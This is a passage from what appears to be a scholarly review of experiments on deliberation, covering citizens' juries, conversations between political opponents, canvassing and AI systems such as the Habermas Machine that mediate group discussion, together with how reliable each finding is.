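Another way to find out what discussion adds is to track when the same people's opinions change. Goodin and Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin?* followed a citizens' jury of twelve people from Far North Queensland, Australia, who spent four days considering the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest. The jurors filled in surveys at the start, after the witnesses had finished, and at the end. Two jurors ranked closing the road first at the start, and seven did at the end. Goodin and Niemeyer found that attitudes changed more while jurors were gathering information than during the formal discussion on the last day, and concluded that private reflection may matter far more than theorists of deliberation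 assume.

However, the jurors did more than think alone before the second survey. According to the timetable in Niemeyer and Blamey (2005), *Deliberation in the Wilderness*, they had already spent a day visiting the road together, questioned witnesses in eight sessions, and held four jury sessions lasting four hours in total. One witness said that local people used the road to reach cheaper shops to the south. During questioning, someone suggested that a town to the north might be cheaper once the full cost of the trip was counted, and exchanges like this made jurors doubt how much the community needed the road. The analysis counts this exchange as information, but it also included an argument and an objection to it.

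Some of the change came from the bus trip rather than from reading or talking. The bus ran late and turned back on the steepest part of the road, so the jurors got out in the rainforest and never reached the isolated communities at the far end. Niemeyer and Blamey think the stop helped turn the jurors towards protecting the forest, and that visiting the communities might have strengthened the case for the road in the same way.

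Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, surveyed three Scottish juries on wind farms four times and also found that opinions moved most during the information phase. They note that this phase includes questions to witnesses and informal talk. The first phase also has an advantage, because people who know little about an issue have the most to learn at the beginning. If the jurors had talked before hearing witnesses, the talk might have seemed more important.

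*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports a Deliberative Poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, that randomised the order in which participants discussed two issues. Half began with whether to expand the local airport, and half with whether towns should share tax revenue. Halfway through, researchers could compare people who had discussed revenue sharing with people who had received the same invitation and briefing, and had met the same kind of strangers, but had discussed the airport instead.

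The formal discussions accounted for much of the change in participants' views on revenue sharing but not on the airport. Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion has larger effects on less prominent issues. According to J-PAL's summary, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, participants had already heard and talked a good deal about the airport. If that is right, fuel tax is more like the airport than like revenue sharing, and a day of discussion would change fewer people's views on it.

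That conclusion rests on two issues and 133 participants. With about 66 people in each half, the formula used for the Finnish experiment puts the smallest detectable difference at about half a standard deviation, and allowing for groups would make it larger. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect on the airport question. Formal discussion in a Deliberative Poll also includes questions to experts, so the experiment separates the effect of the whole discussion programme from that of the reading and the invitation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of citizens talking to each other.

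### Six thousand people on a forum

The largest trial came closest to isolating the effect of the other participants. In *Measuring the 'deliberative quality' of an online experimental mini-public*, Smith, Wales and colleagues (2009) randomly divided 6,009 people from a British survey panel into three groups of about 2,000. One group could use a moderated online forum on antisocial behaviour by young people and on relations between communities, with new videos and reading every two days. The second had the same materials and could post in an identical forum, but could not see what anyone else had written. The third only answered surveys.

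The researchers compared the three groups as assigned and found no systematic differences in their answers to the questions about antisocial behaviour. One reason is that, of the 2,004 people invited to the shared forum, only 1,073 logged in and 526 posted something.

Smith and colleagues estimated the effect on those who posted by using a statistical model to infer which members of the control group would have posted if invited. Among posters, the average effect on nine policy questions was 0.40 on the shared forum and 0.06 on the forum where nobody could read anyone else's posts. Those who could see other people's posts were less likely to have opened the background materials (40 percent against 63 percent), so the researchers concluded that the exchange between participants had moved their opinions.

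The estimate for posters may be unreliable. The model assumes that an invitation had no effect on people who did not post, so the shift in the whole group should equal the shift among posters multiplied by the share who posted. On whether to provide more activities for young people, the model estimates a shift of 0.62 among posters. A quarter of the group posted, so the whole group should have shifted by about 0.16. The measured shift was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.10. Either people who read without posting moved in the opposite direction, which would violate the model's assumption, or the estimate for posters is too high.

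*Taking political engagement online* (Smith, John and Sturgis, 2013), the published version of the trial, describes the shifts as modest and the contributors as a small, self-selecting minority who made little use of the background information. Contributors were more often women, older people and people already interested in politics. Another paper on the trial, *Deliberation and internet engagement* (Sturgis, Smith and colleagues), concludes that this kind of participation tends to reinforce existing political inequalities. An open forum may therefore change its users' opinions without informing them nearly as well as a mini-public would.

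### Why the findings conflict

How well discussion compares with thinking alone depends a lot on how hard the solitary group had to work. Discussion can look very effective when the other group is merely given reading. In an Irish study, *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*, O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2012) compared 100 people who attended a weekend of moderated discussion with 101 who had only agreed to read the same papers on the economy. Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49 to 91 percent among those who attended but barely changed in the reading group.

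The Irish researchers did not assign people at random. The readers had said they couldn't spare the weekend, they were already less interested in politics, and nobody checked that they had read anything. Deliberators changed their individual opinions significantly more than readers did on only two of the eight questions covered by the papers, and the two expert speakers agreed with each other on both. Hearing two experts agree in person may have persuaded people without much help from the discussion. Minozzi and colleagues made their solitary group go through the materials, and that group achieved more than half of the gain that discussion produced.

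The choice of outcome matters just as much. In the immigration experiment, someone looking only at the quiz would conclude that people can think about politics perfectly well alone, while someone looking only at satisfaction would recommend discussion. The Australian jury study measured changes in policy rankings, which a site visit can greatly affect. None of these outcomes directly measures whether people could give better reasons afterwards, which is what the argumentative theory is mainly about.

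### Challenge or company

Suppose a commuter in the fuel tax group writes that rural hauliers can simply switch to electric lorries. In a discussion, the haulier replies that she has four years left to pay on a diesel one, and the commuter has to find an answer or give up the point. The commuter benefits partly from being challenged on a weakness in what they actually said. They may also benefit from having a human partner, who means the objection, will pay the tax, and is someone the commuter may want to convince or avoid offending.

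The experiments on solitary thought all remove both challenge and company. In the immigration study, people working alone encountered general arguments for and against each policy, but nobody responded to their own opinions. On the British forum without visible posts, members wrote to an audience that never answered. When discussion does better than these conditions, the reason could be the challenge or the company, and in the immigration study it could also be the extra time.

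To separate the effect of being challenged from the effect of having company, researchers would need one group that receives objections to its own arguments from a written script or an AI system, and another that hears the same objections from a person over the same interface for the same length of time. If each effect accounted for half of the 2.5-point gap in the immigration study, researchers would need about four times as many participants, some 1,600, to detect either effect as reliably as Minozzi and colleagues detected the whole gap.

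Some evidence suggests that people benefit from answering arguments without a partner. *Exploring the Mechanisms of Deliberation and Opinion Change* (Tabero, Maier and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier German experiment in which participants responded to written arguments about voting rights for non-citizens. Afterwards they gave a wider range of arguments, and more complex ones, than people who had only read information or had done neither. Their opinions became clearer but did not shift.

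Tabero and colleagues designed a British version that adds live text chat between participants and tests each activity with and without background information. It can show whether live exchange does more than responding alone. But a chat partner, unlike a fixed set of arguments, replies to what a participant has just said, so an advantage for chat could still come from better-aimed objections rather than from the partner being human.

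## Experiments on conversation between political opponents

The group experiments produced much better evidence on knowledge and opinions than on trust and tolerance. Researchers who study political opponents in pairs or small groups have concentrated on feelings. They bring together people who vote for different parties, let them talk for between eight minutes and an afternoon, and then ask each what they think of the other side's voters in general. Most use a feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

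Most of this work builds on the contact hypothesis of the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1954 that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice when the two sides have equal status, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of the authorities. A single conversation between strangers meets few of these conditions, so it was not obvious that it would reduce prejudice.

### Feelings after one conversation

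The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Dominik Stecula ran one of the first such experiments around Philadelphia in 2018 and 2019, and reported it in their book *We Need to Talk* (2021). According to the Polarization Research Lab's summary of the book, 553 participants across 28 sessions talked for about 15 minutes in groups of four to six. Some groups mixed Democrats and Republicans, who had just read an article about how much the parties agree. Other groups included members of only one party, who had read that the partisan divide was growing. The control groups were also mixed, but they read and talked about holidays on the Jersey Shore.

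In *Talking across the political aisle isn’t a cure-all*, Stecuła and Levendusky report that people in mixed groups that discussed politics became almost 20 percent less hostile to the other party, compared with the control groups. Sitting at a table with opponents can't explain this, unless people in the control groups never found out who belonged to which party. But the encouraging article may explain part of it, because all the mixed groups that discussed politics had read it. The conversations had little effect on strong partisans.

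Germany Talks, which the newspaper *Die Zeit* started in 2017, offers a less artificial setting. It matches strangers who disagree about politics and invites them to meet. People answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether Germany should have stricter border controls, and an algorithm looks for a partner within 20 kilometres whose answers differ from theirs on as many questions as possible. About 4,200 pairs met on one day in September 2018, mostly in cafés, parks and homes. They had no moderator or rules, and those in the researchers' sample talked for 140 minutes on average.

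In *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization*, Fang, Heuser and Stötzer (2023) studied a programme in which both partners had to accept a match after reading a short introduction. Because the researchers could not randomly assign who would meet, they looked only at people who had accepted first, and compared those whose partner then accepted with those whose partner did not. Everyone in the comparison wanted to meet, and the remaining decision was their partner's. The researchers also adjusted for the information in the introduction, except the names and free-text answers, which they never saw.

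Among the 748 people whose partner disagreed with them on at least four of the seven questions, those who got the chance to meet scored 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of affective polarization a week later than those who did not. The index covers stereotypes, such as the belief that people with opposing views are poorly informed, and willingness to have such a person in one's circle. About one in eight of the accepted pairs never met, so the effect on those who did is probably closer to 0.32. Participants were better educated and further to the left than other Germans, and only 7 percent supported the far-right AfD.

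Fang and colleagues also found a change in trust, which few other studies of deliberation have measured well. An index of participants' belief that most people in Germany can be trusted and care about others rose by 0.20 standard deviations. The rise was clearer for caring than for trust, and the overall rise was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for answers in an earlier survey. But most pairs had already been in touch by email by the time of that survey, which may have raised their trust before they met.

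In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) paired political opponents for video calls, which they call "face-to-face" although the participants never shared a room. In their first experiment, 478 Americans talked for about 12 minutes with someone from the other party about what a perfect day would look like. Only half of the pairs learned beforehand that they were talking to an opponent. People who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees (0.34 standard deviations) warmer on the feeling thermometer than those who didn't. Santoro and Broockman compare this with undoing about two decades of growing hostility between the parties.

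Rossiter and Carlson (2022), in *Partisan Group Threat and the Consequences of Cross-partisan Conversation*, ran their experiment at a much harder moment, just after Joe Biden's inauguration in January 2021. They had 578 people either chat by text with an opponent for eight minutes about the 2020 election or write a short essay about it alone. Those who chatted became 6.2 degrees warmer than the essay writers. The researchers had expected Republicans, most of whom said they felt like losers in politics, to benefit less, but found no evidence of this.

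*Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, by Combs, Tierney and colleagues, tested slower and more anonymous conversations. The researchers paid Americans to try an app on which they exchanged messages about immigration or gun control for up to a week, under a pseudonym. Participants didn't know that the app always paired them with an opponent. On an index of 21 questions about feelings and policy views, those who had at least ten exchanges became 0.22 standard deviations less polarized than people who wrote an essay. On feelings alone the difference was 0.14, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.33, so the evidence that anonymous messages made people like the other side more is weak. FORRT's entry of the same title, in a database of replications, records that Lacko and Prošek reproduced the calculations in 2025, but that in their Bayesian re-analysis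 only two of the results were more likely than no effect.

| Study | Channel and length | Comparison group | Gain in feelings toward the other side | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stecuła and Levendusky | in person, 15 minutes, small groups | mixed groups talking about holidays | hostility down by almost 20% | straight away |
| Fang and colleagues | in person, 140 minutes, pairs | people whose partner did not accept | 0.28 SD | after a week |
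| Santoro and Broockman | video, 12 minutes, pairs | same conversation, partner's party not revealed | 9 degrees, 0.34 SD | straight away |
| Rossiter and Carlson | live text, 8 minutes, pairs | essay written alone | 6.2 degrees, about 0.23 SD | straight away |
| Combs and colleagues | posted messages, up to a week, pairs | essay written alone | 0.14 SD, not significant | after several days |

The figure of 0.23 for Rossiter and Carlson is converted from their 6.2-degree change in warmth. They report 0.55, which looks larger than Santoro and Broockman's 0.34 even though the change in degrees is smaller, probably because they divided by the spread of people's *changes* in warmth, which is much narrower than the spread of warmth itself. In Santoro and Broockman's data, 9 degrees equals 0.34 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 26 degrees and 6.2 degrees is about 0.23 standard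 deviations.

In the table, video has larger effects than live text, and live text has larger effects than posted messages, roughly as social presence theory predicts. Meeting in person does not have a larger effect than video. But the rows differ in almost everything, not only the channel. Santoro and Broockman's comparison group had a pleasant talk with a stranger, while the German comparison group met nobody. The German figure also measures the effect that remained after a week.

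None of these researchers randomly assigned opponents to talk in person or online. The closest comparison comes from the 2021 edition of Germany Talks, which moved online because of the pandemic. According to Fang and colleagues, the economists Adrian Blattner and Martin Koenen found that these conversations, like those in 2018, reduced hostility but did not bring people's views closer together. However, participants could have several conversations in 2021, and Blattner and Koenen estimated the effect differently.

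### What the opponents talk about

Santoro and Broockman ran a second experiment with 338 people to test whether the topic matters. Talking about a perfect day again raised warmth, by 0.41 standard deviations, among people who knew they were talking to an opponent. Other pairs had to explain what they liked about their own party. They became no warmer toward the other side and felt less listened to, by 0.67 standard deviations.

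A third set of pairs told each other what they disliked about the opposing party. These conversations lasted longest, at about 18 minutes, and left people more convinced that the two sides should talk. In recordings, the researchers heard many people agree with criticisms of their own party, which is easier to do when they don't have to defend it.

The abstract's claim that conversations about disagreement "had no effects" on affective polarization is too strong for these last pairs. Their estimated gain in warmth was 0.15 standard deviations, and the reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.38. With only about 85 people per condition, the experiment could not rule out a gain as large as the one in the first experiment.

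In other experiments, opponents who talked about politics did come to like the other side more. In Germany, pairs were more likely to discuss a subject if they had disagreed on it. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Is depolarization possible*, Erin Rossiter compared political chat, non-political chat and no chat, and found that both kinds of conversation reduced affective polarization. People who talked about politics also learned more about the other party and became more willing to have another such conversation. Fang and colleagues suggest that the German results differ from Santoro and Broockman's because the German meetings were long enough for people both to argue and to talk about other things. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Rossiter and Carlson's pairs had eight minutes and discussed a disputed election. The wording of the task may matter more. Santoro and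 Broockman deliberately asked about party loyalty because ordinary Democrats and Republicans often agree on particular issues.

People can also warm to opponents without debating them. In *Defusing political animosity in the United States*, Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues (2025) had Republicans and Democrats cooperate anonymously on a live online quiz, which meets two of Allport's conditions that conversation often doesn't. In an interview for the *Q&A with Members Series* of EGAP, a network of field researchers, researchers discuss "Red/Blue" workshops in which participants talk mostly with their own side and learn about the other without debating policy. The workshops also reduced affective polarization but did not change policy views.

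Knowing the partner's party seems to matter. In the experiment by Combs and colleagues, feelings toward the other party hardly moved (0.05) when the app hid the partner's party, presumably because people learn nothing about opponents in general from a nice stranger whose party they don't know. More surprisingly, when the app wrongly told people that their partner was from their own party, their overall polarization fell about as much as it did among people who knew the truth. Combs and colleagues suspect that discovering disagreement within one's own party also breaks down stereotypes, but their sample was too small to compare the versions of the app precisely.

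This does not mean that opponents reason better together. In Germany, 60 percent of those who met thought that their views and their partner's had moved somewhat closer. Yet their answers before and after showed that people who met a partner with opposing views had not become more moderate. Only people who happened to meet a like-minded partner changed noticeably, becoming more extreme by about 0.15 standard deviations. *Polarizing effect of partisan echo chambers* reports that, in a British experiment, like-minded group discussions left people more hostile to the other side than mixed ones did.

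*Talking Across the Aisle*, by Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi, tested whether people learn from political opponents by having Democrats and Republicans talk by video about facts relevant to policy. Participants had more to learn from the other side than from their own, as one would expect if the two sides follow different news. But *Bridging the divide*, an account of the experiment published by the European university alliance CIVICA, reports that they learned slightly less from opponents, partly because they were sceptical of what opponents told them. Mill's case for hearing the other side from people who believe it assumes a listener who is willing to take them seriously.

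### How long the warmth lasts

When Rossiter and Carlson surveyed people again after three days, the gain had shrunk from 6.2 degrees to 4.5. At that rate, half of it would be gone within a week and almost all of it within three months. Fading usually slows after the first few days, so this estimate may be too pessimistic. But when Santoro and Broockman surveyed their participants again after three months, the gain of 9 degrees had disappeared.

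Levendusky and Stecula still found some effect after a week, though only 35 percent of their participants answered the second survey. According to the CIVICA account, the effect of the conversations about facts lasted three months. It is not clear why the effect of one short video conversation should last when that of another didn't. Across the field, effects usually seem to fade quickly. Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can’t Reduce Partisan Animosity*, describes a paper in the journal *PNAS* that assessed 77 treatments from 25 studies, along with two large new experiments, and found modest effects that soon vanished. Those treatments include much more than conversation.

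These effects unsurprisingly fade, since people go back to the same friends and the same news after a pleasant fifteen-minute conversation. Dewey thought attachment grew out of years of contact with neighbours, and no experiment with political opponents has yet lasted long enough to test that.

### Canvassers who listen

Some of the longest-lasting effects come from a different kind of conversation, in which only one person has training. In 2015, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied canvassers in Miami who went door to door talking to voters about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters what they thought, without arguing or showing disapproval, then encouraged them to describe a time when others had judged them for being different and to connect it with what transgender people go through. Canvassers talked to a comparison group about recycling.

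Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that a conversation of about ten minutes with a canvasser raised acceptance of transgender people. Fang and colleagues quote the increase as 0.45 standard deviations after three days and 0.3 after three weeks, and Broockman and Kalla still detected an effect after three months. The effect did not depend on whether the canvasser was transgender.

Kalla and Broockman (2020) later ran three larger experiments with nearly 7,000 voters. In one, on unauthorised immigrants, conversations in which canvassers only presented arguments had no effect. Otherwise identical conversations that added a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories made voters less hostile for at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, much smaller than in Miami. Telephone conversations also worked, but the researchers did not randomly assign voters from the same pool to the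 door or the phone, so the results can't show how much meeting in person adds.

The canvassers in the 2020 experiment both listened and swapped stories, so it is hard to tell what the listening contributed. *Listen for a Change?* (2025), by Erik Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Roni Porat, tested the two separately with about 1,500 people. In short video conversations about unauthorised immigrants, trained canvassers varied whether they told a personal story and whether they listened attentively and without judgment. Telling a story reduced prejudice for at least five weeks. Attentive listening made people think better of the canvasser but did not make the conversation more persuasive.

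That casts some doubt on a popular idea about why these conversations work, but it may not tell us much about deliberation. A canvasser has a goal and a script, and doesn't expect to change their own mind. The haulier and the commuter both have something to learn, and each may need to feel heard before they will say what really worries them. Listening could therefore matter more in their conversation than it does in canvassing. Canvassing may also change the people who do it. Activists' hostility to the other party fell considerably in three campaigns, conducted by phone and at the door, but there was no comparison group of activists who didn't canvass.

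### Voice, face and timing

Face-to-face conversation differs from typed conversation in several ways, and psychologists have tried to find out which ones matter. Juliana Schroeder, Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley (2017) recorded people explaining their views on presidential candidates and divisive issues such as abortion. Other people then watched the video, listened to the audio alone or read a transcript. Those who disagreed with a speaker rated the speaker as more thoughtful and rational when they heard the voice than when they read the same words. Adding video to the audio made little further difference.

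This experiment is the cleanest test of voice alone, because the words were identical across conditions. Seeing the speaker's face added little. But the listeners couldn't reply, and the researchers measured whether an opponent seemed to have a capable human mind, not whether listeners felt warmth or tolerance toward them.

Nathan Bos and colleagues (2002) studied trust by having 66 groups of three play an investment game that posed a social dilemma. The groups could talk in person, by video, by audio or by text chat. Groups that used text cooperated least. Video and audio groups did nearly as well as those who met in person, though they took longer to reach full cooperation, and their cooperation was more easily disrupted when somebody cheated. The small gap between audio and video suggests that seeing the face adds little to hearing the voice. The gap between audio and text is harder to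 interpret, because people also say much more in the same time when they speak. The players were strangers whose conflict was financial, not political.

Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of communication in such games found a similar pattern. On average, communication raised cooperation by about 1.2 standard deviations when people talked in person and by about 0.5 when they wrote messages. The meta-analysis that Mendelberg reports did not make this comparison. But Balliet compared different studies, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the games or the players. The comparison also can't separate the effects of voice, face and speed.

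Live timing has its own effect on how connected people feel. Namkje Koudenburg, Tom Postmes and Ernestine Gordijn (2013) had pairs talk over headsets and secretly delayed the sound for some of them. Pairs with a delay felt less of a bond, whatever they talked about. All the pairs could hear but not see each other, so only the timing differed. The experiment by Roos, Koudenburg and Postmes, in which chat groups felt ignored, removed face, voice and shared place together and kept the exchange nearly live, so we can't tell from it which of the three people missed.

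The evidence is therefore strongest for voice and smooth timing, and a telephone call offers both. This fits the results on canvassing by phone and makes typed chat the most doubtful substitute for a meeting. Even so, Rossiter and Carlson's participants became warmer toward each other's parties, though they could neither hear nor see each other.

### Whether the internet makes people hostile

One explanation for hostile political discussion online is that people behave worse when they can't see or hear how others react. Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen (2022) call this the mismatch hypothesis, because it holds that human social instincts developed for meeting in person and work badly online. They tested it with surveys and experiments on more than 8,000 people in the United States and Denmark.

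Bor and Petersen found little evidence that going online made people behave worse, although their participants found political discussion more hostile online than offline. The people who were hostile online were mostly the same people who were hostile offline, and they tended to care a lot about status. Their hostility was just more visible to strangers online.

People can encounter more hostility online than in person even if nobody behaves worse online, because an online discussion can include many more people. If 3 percent of people are hostile in any political discussion, a random group of five in a pub has a 14 percent chance of including at least one of them, while a thread with fifty contributors has a 78 percent chance. The real gap is probably wider, because people can choose whom they go to the pub with.

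This account also explains why opponents who typed to each other in the experiments mostly got on, since each person talked to one stranger without an audience. It also fits what Roos and colleagues found, since chat can feel ruder than talk even when nobody means any harm.

The experiments may also have been calm partly because of who took part. Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people, of whom 986 began the survey and entered the conversation room, and 478 had a conversation. Blattner and Rasocha (2025), in *Breaking the Bubble*, paid Brazilians well to talk to supporters of the other side, so as to reach people who would otherwise stay away, and found that the most hostile partisans avoid such conversations. In Germany, where participants had volunteered to meet an opponent, about 1 percent reported a loud or heated dispute. That is encouraging for organisers of such programmes, but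 it doesn't show what would happen if they could recruit the people who post the angriest comments.

### Warmth without tolerance

Nearly all the gains described so far are greater warmth, more trust or a better opinion of the other side, and none of these amounts to tolerance. After a good talk with the haulier, the commuter may like hauliers much more and still want the police to ban their slow-driving protest on the motorway.

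Santoro and Broockman looked for changes beyond warmth and found almost none. Their first experiment measured nine attitudes that matter for democracy, including support for cooperation between the parties and willingness to vote against a politician of one's own party who broke democratic norms. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found no significant change in any of the nine, even immediately after the conversation. They had thought that warmth toward the other party's voters might extend to its politicians and then strengthen support for democratic norms, but it did not extend to the politicians.

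Rossiter and Carlson's results were similar. People who had chatted with an opponent became more willing to have one as a neighbour or friend, but not more confident that officials had run the 2020 election well. They also showed no more support for democratic values on a set of seven questions. Rossiter and Carlson note that other attempts to reduce affective polarization have also failed to improve such attitudes.

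These null results have limits too. The main estimates in both of Santoro and Broockman's experiments had standard errors of up to 0.1 standard deviations. If the estimates for democratic attitudes were about as precise, the experiments could easily have missed a real effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The questions were also only loosely related to tolerance. People's views on how officials ran an election, or on a politician who breaks the rules, don't show whether they would let opponents hold a rally in their town. The German researchers asked how willing people were to have an opponent in their own circle, which has more to do with friendship than with rights.

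Mutz's finding that people who hear opposing views tend to be more tolerant comes mainly from surveys, where tolerant people may simply be more willing to listen. In Santoro and Broockman's experiments, the only sign of a similar effect was that pairs who criticised each other's parties afterwards thought it more important for the two sides to talk. Being willing to hear opponents out is a large part of tolerance. Pairs who talked about a perfect day became the warmest towards their opponents but showed no such change.

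Canvassing experiments come closer to showing that conversation can make people more willing to extend equal rights to others. In later surveys of Miami voters, Broockman and Kalla found that those who had talked with canvassers about transgender people were also more likely to support a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, even after seeing arguments against it. But nobody had asked these voters to extend the same rights to people who voted for the other party.

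## Experiments in which AI mediates between people

Most of the conversations between opponents went well, but researchers had to match the partners and set the topics. Mini-publics go further and put a trained moderator in every small group. AI can take over some of this work. It can run the discussion, write down what a group agrees on, or change what people say to each other and how they prepare.

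The systems in the table differ most in how much contact they leave between the participants.

| System | What the AI does | Do participants address each other? | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford platform | runs the speaking queue and agenda | yes, by video | Stanford's own software | 2021 |
| Habermas Machine | drafts a statement for the group | no | two versions of Chinchilla | January to August 2023 |
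| Rephrasing assistant | suggests kinder wordings | yes, by text | GPT-3 | October 2022 |
| AI Reflector | asks each person questions beforehand | yes, by text, afterwards | Gemma 4 | published October 2026 |
| Interviewer and opinion map | interviews people and plays their recordings to others | no | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | published April 2026 |
| Sway | joins a chat between two students | yes, by text | chat assistant called Guide | in use by 2025 |

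Most of these models are older than those now in use. A newer model would probably write better drafts and rewordings, but it is less clear whether it would change how people feel about strangers they never meet.

### Software that runs the discussion

The Stanford platform, which moderated a third of the groups in the Finnish experiment, hosts video discussions of about ten people. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue and gets 45 seconds. The software prompts people who have said nothing, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and takes the group through a list of proposals with arguments for and against each. Participants vote on whether they have discussed a proposal enough and whether they have covered both sides. They also choose two questions for the experts.

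The queue gives quiet people a turn, but it slows down replies. With three people already waiting, someone who wants to answer a point has to wait more than two minutes, and by then the group may be discussing something else, as happened in the typed chats. Only an experiment that varied the queue could show how much this delay harms the discussion.

America in One Room: Climate and Energy, a 2021 Deliberative Poll, relied entirely on this software. Its 962 participants met in 104 groups, while a separate sample of 661 people only answered the questionnaires. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always toward doing more about climate change. On many issues, support among Republicans rose from around 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Democrats became more willing to accept new nuclear power stations.

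The organisers looked most closely at 27 questions on which the two parties' supporters had started far apart. On 22 of them, participants' answers changed significantly compared with the control group's. The parties' average positions also moved closer together, mainly because Republicans moved. Because no group in 2021 had a human moderator, these results can't separate the automated moderator's contribution from the effect of the whole event.

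The first America in One Room, by comparison, used human moderators. It brought more than 500 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss five issues in groups. There too, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on the issues that divided them most and became less hostile to each other.

The similar results are encouraging, but the two events can't show whether the format made a difference, because participants weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. The events took place two years apart, under different presidents and on different topics, and both the channel and the moderator changed. The measure of polarization also changed. The 2019 analysis used 26 questions on which at least half of each party's supporters took opposite sides and at least 15 percent of each were at opposite extremes. Only nine of the climate questions met both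 conditions, so the organisers kept only the second, which gave them 27 questions. If the online groups started closer together on some of those questions, similar results would not mean that the formats work equally well.

Participants in the online poll rated the automated moderator at least as highly as participants in earlier polls had rated human moderators, though this comparison is also between different events. In the Finnish experiment, which assigned moderators at random, groups with an automated moderator were the least satisfied.

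A year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, researchers surveyed both groups again. Taking part had no clear direct effect on which party people wanted to control Congress. But among people who had deliberated, those who said climate mattered to their vote were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress, while in the control group the two views were hardly related. The organisers conclude that the event produced more "deliberative voters", who connect their vote to an issue they have thought about. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect would be, because the event may have changed which people said climate mattered to their vote, so those people may not be comparable across the two groups.

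### A statement for people who never meet

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is designed to do a different part of the moderator's job, working out what a group can agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The system used Chinchilla, a model that was already old when the results were published.

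Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending about 15 minutes on each.

1. Each person had five minutes to write a paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, reasons for it. Nobody else in the group saw it.
2. One model, trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, wrote 16 candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, given what that person had written.
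4. The software held an election with these predicted rankings and kept the winner. It repeated the process to produce several statements.
5. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and each wrote a private criticism of the winner.
6. The machine used the criticisms to write new statements, and the participants ranked them again.

The software does more than summarize opinions, because it holds a simulated election among candidate statements. Suppose there are three statements on the fuel tax. A would raise it now, B would raise it but phase it in for rural hauliers, and C would leave it alone. The model predicts that two people would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. The software compares the statements in pairs. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one person ranks it first.

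If three of the five prefer A to everything else, A wins every pair, however strongly the other two object. The election therefore finds a compromise when opinion is split around a middle position, but it doesn't protect a minority from a settled majority. Rankings ignore how much people care. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that counting strength of feeling would reward people for exaggerating. They add that designers could choose a different rule that gives minorities more weight.

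To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers ran 75 groups of six in which one member, chosen at random, acted as mediator. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred, but they were members of the public, not professionals, and a skilled facilitator might have matched the AI. The AI had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds while the humans took several minutes.

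The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human-written ones, and participants liked longer statements. They still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary also reports higher "perceived fairness" for them. But the machine and human statements did not differ significantly on the panel's most direct questions about fairness, which were whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly and whether it included the minority view.

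The researchers measured division with an index of group agreement, the gap between the percentage of a group that agrees with a proposal and the percentage that disagrees. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The index rose by about 8 points on average, the same gain as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth group that had split three to two. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent.

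In another experiment, 372 people read and rated the opinions of the others in their group, without any statement from the machine, and agreement did not change. Tessler and colleagues present this as evidence that mediation does more than an exchange of views. But this exchange was very limited, because nobody could reply. The groups also skipped the stage in which people write criticisms, so they had less reason to think about what the others had written.

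The AI may not have been essential to the effect. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged in much the same way when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement. A person who collects everyone's views in private and proposes a group statement may achieve most of what the AI does, at least in a group of five.

### What happened to minorities

To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers and placed each opinion and statement on a line from disagreeing to agreeing. They then calculated how much weight each side had in the statement. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average, and its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If opponents of a fuel tax stand at 0 and supporters at 1, a group with 29 percent opponents would get a first statement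 at 0.71 and a revised one at 0.64. The measure is rough, since positions on the line account for only about 41 percent of the variation in how people rated their own views.

The statements moved toward the minority's view, but participants tended to move toward the majority's. The majority side grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions that began with disagreement, and the minority side in 20 to 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that people had shifted simply because they saw more statements on the majority's side. Dissenters who see their objection included in a statement may become more willing to accept the rest of it. That can be a reasonable response to a fair compromise, or it can mean that good writing made the objection seem less important even though nobody answered it.

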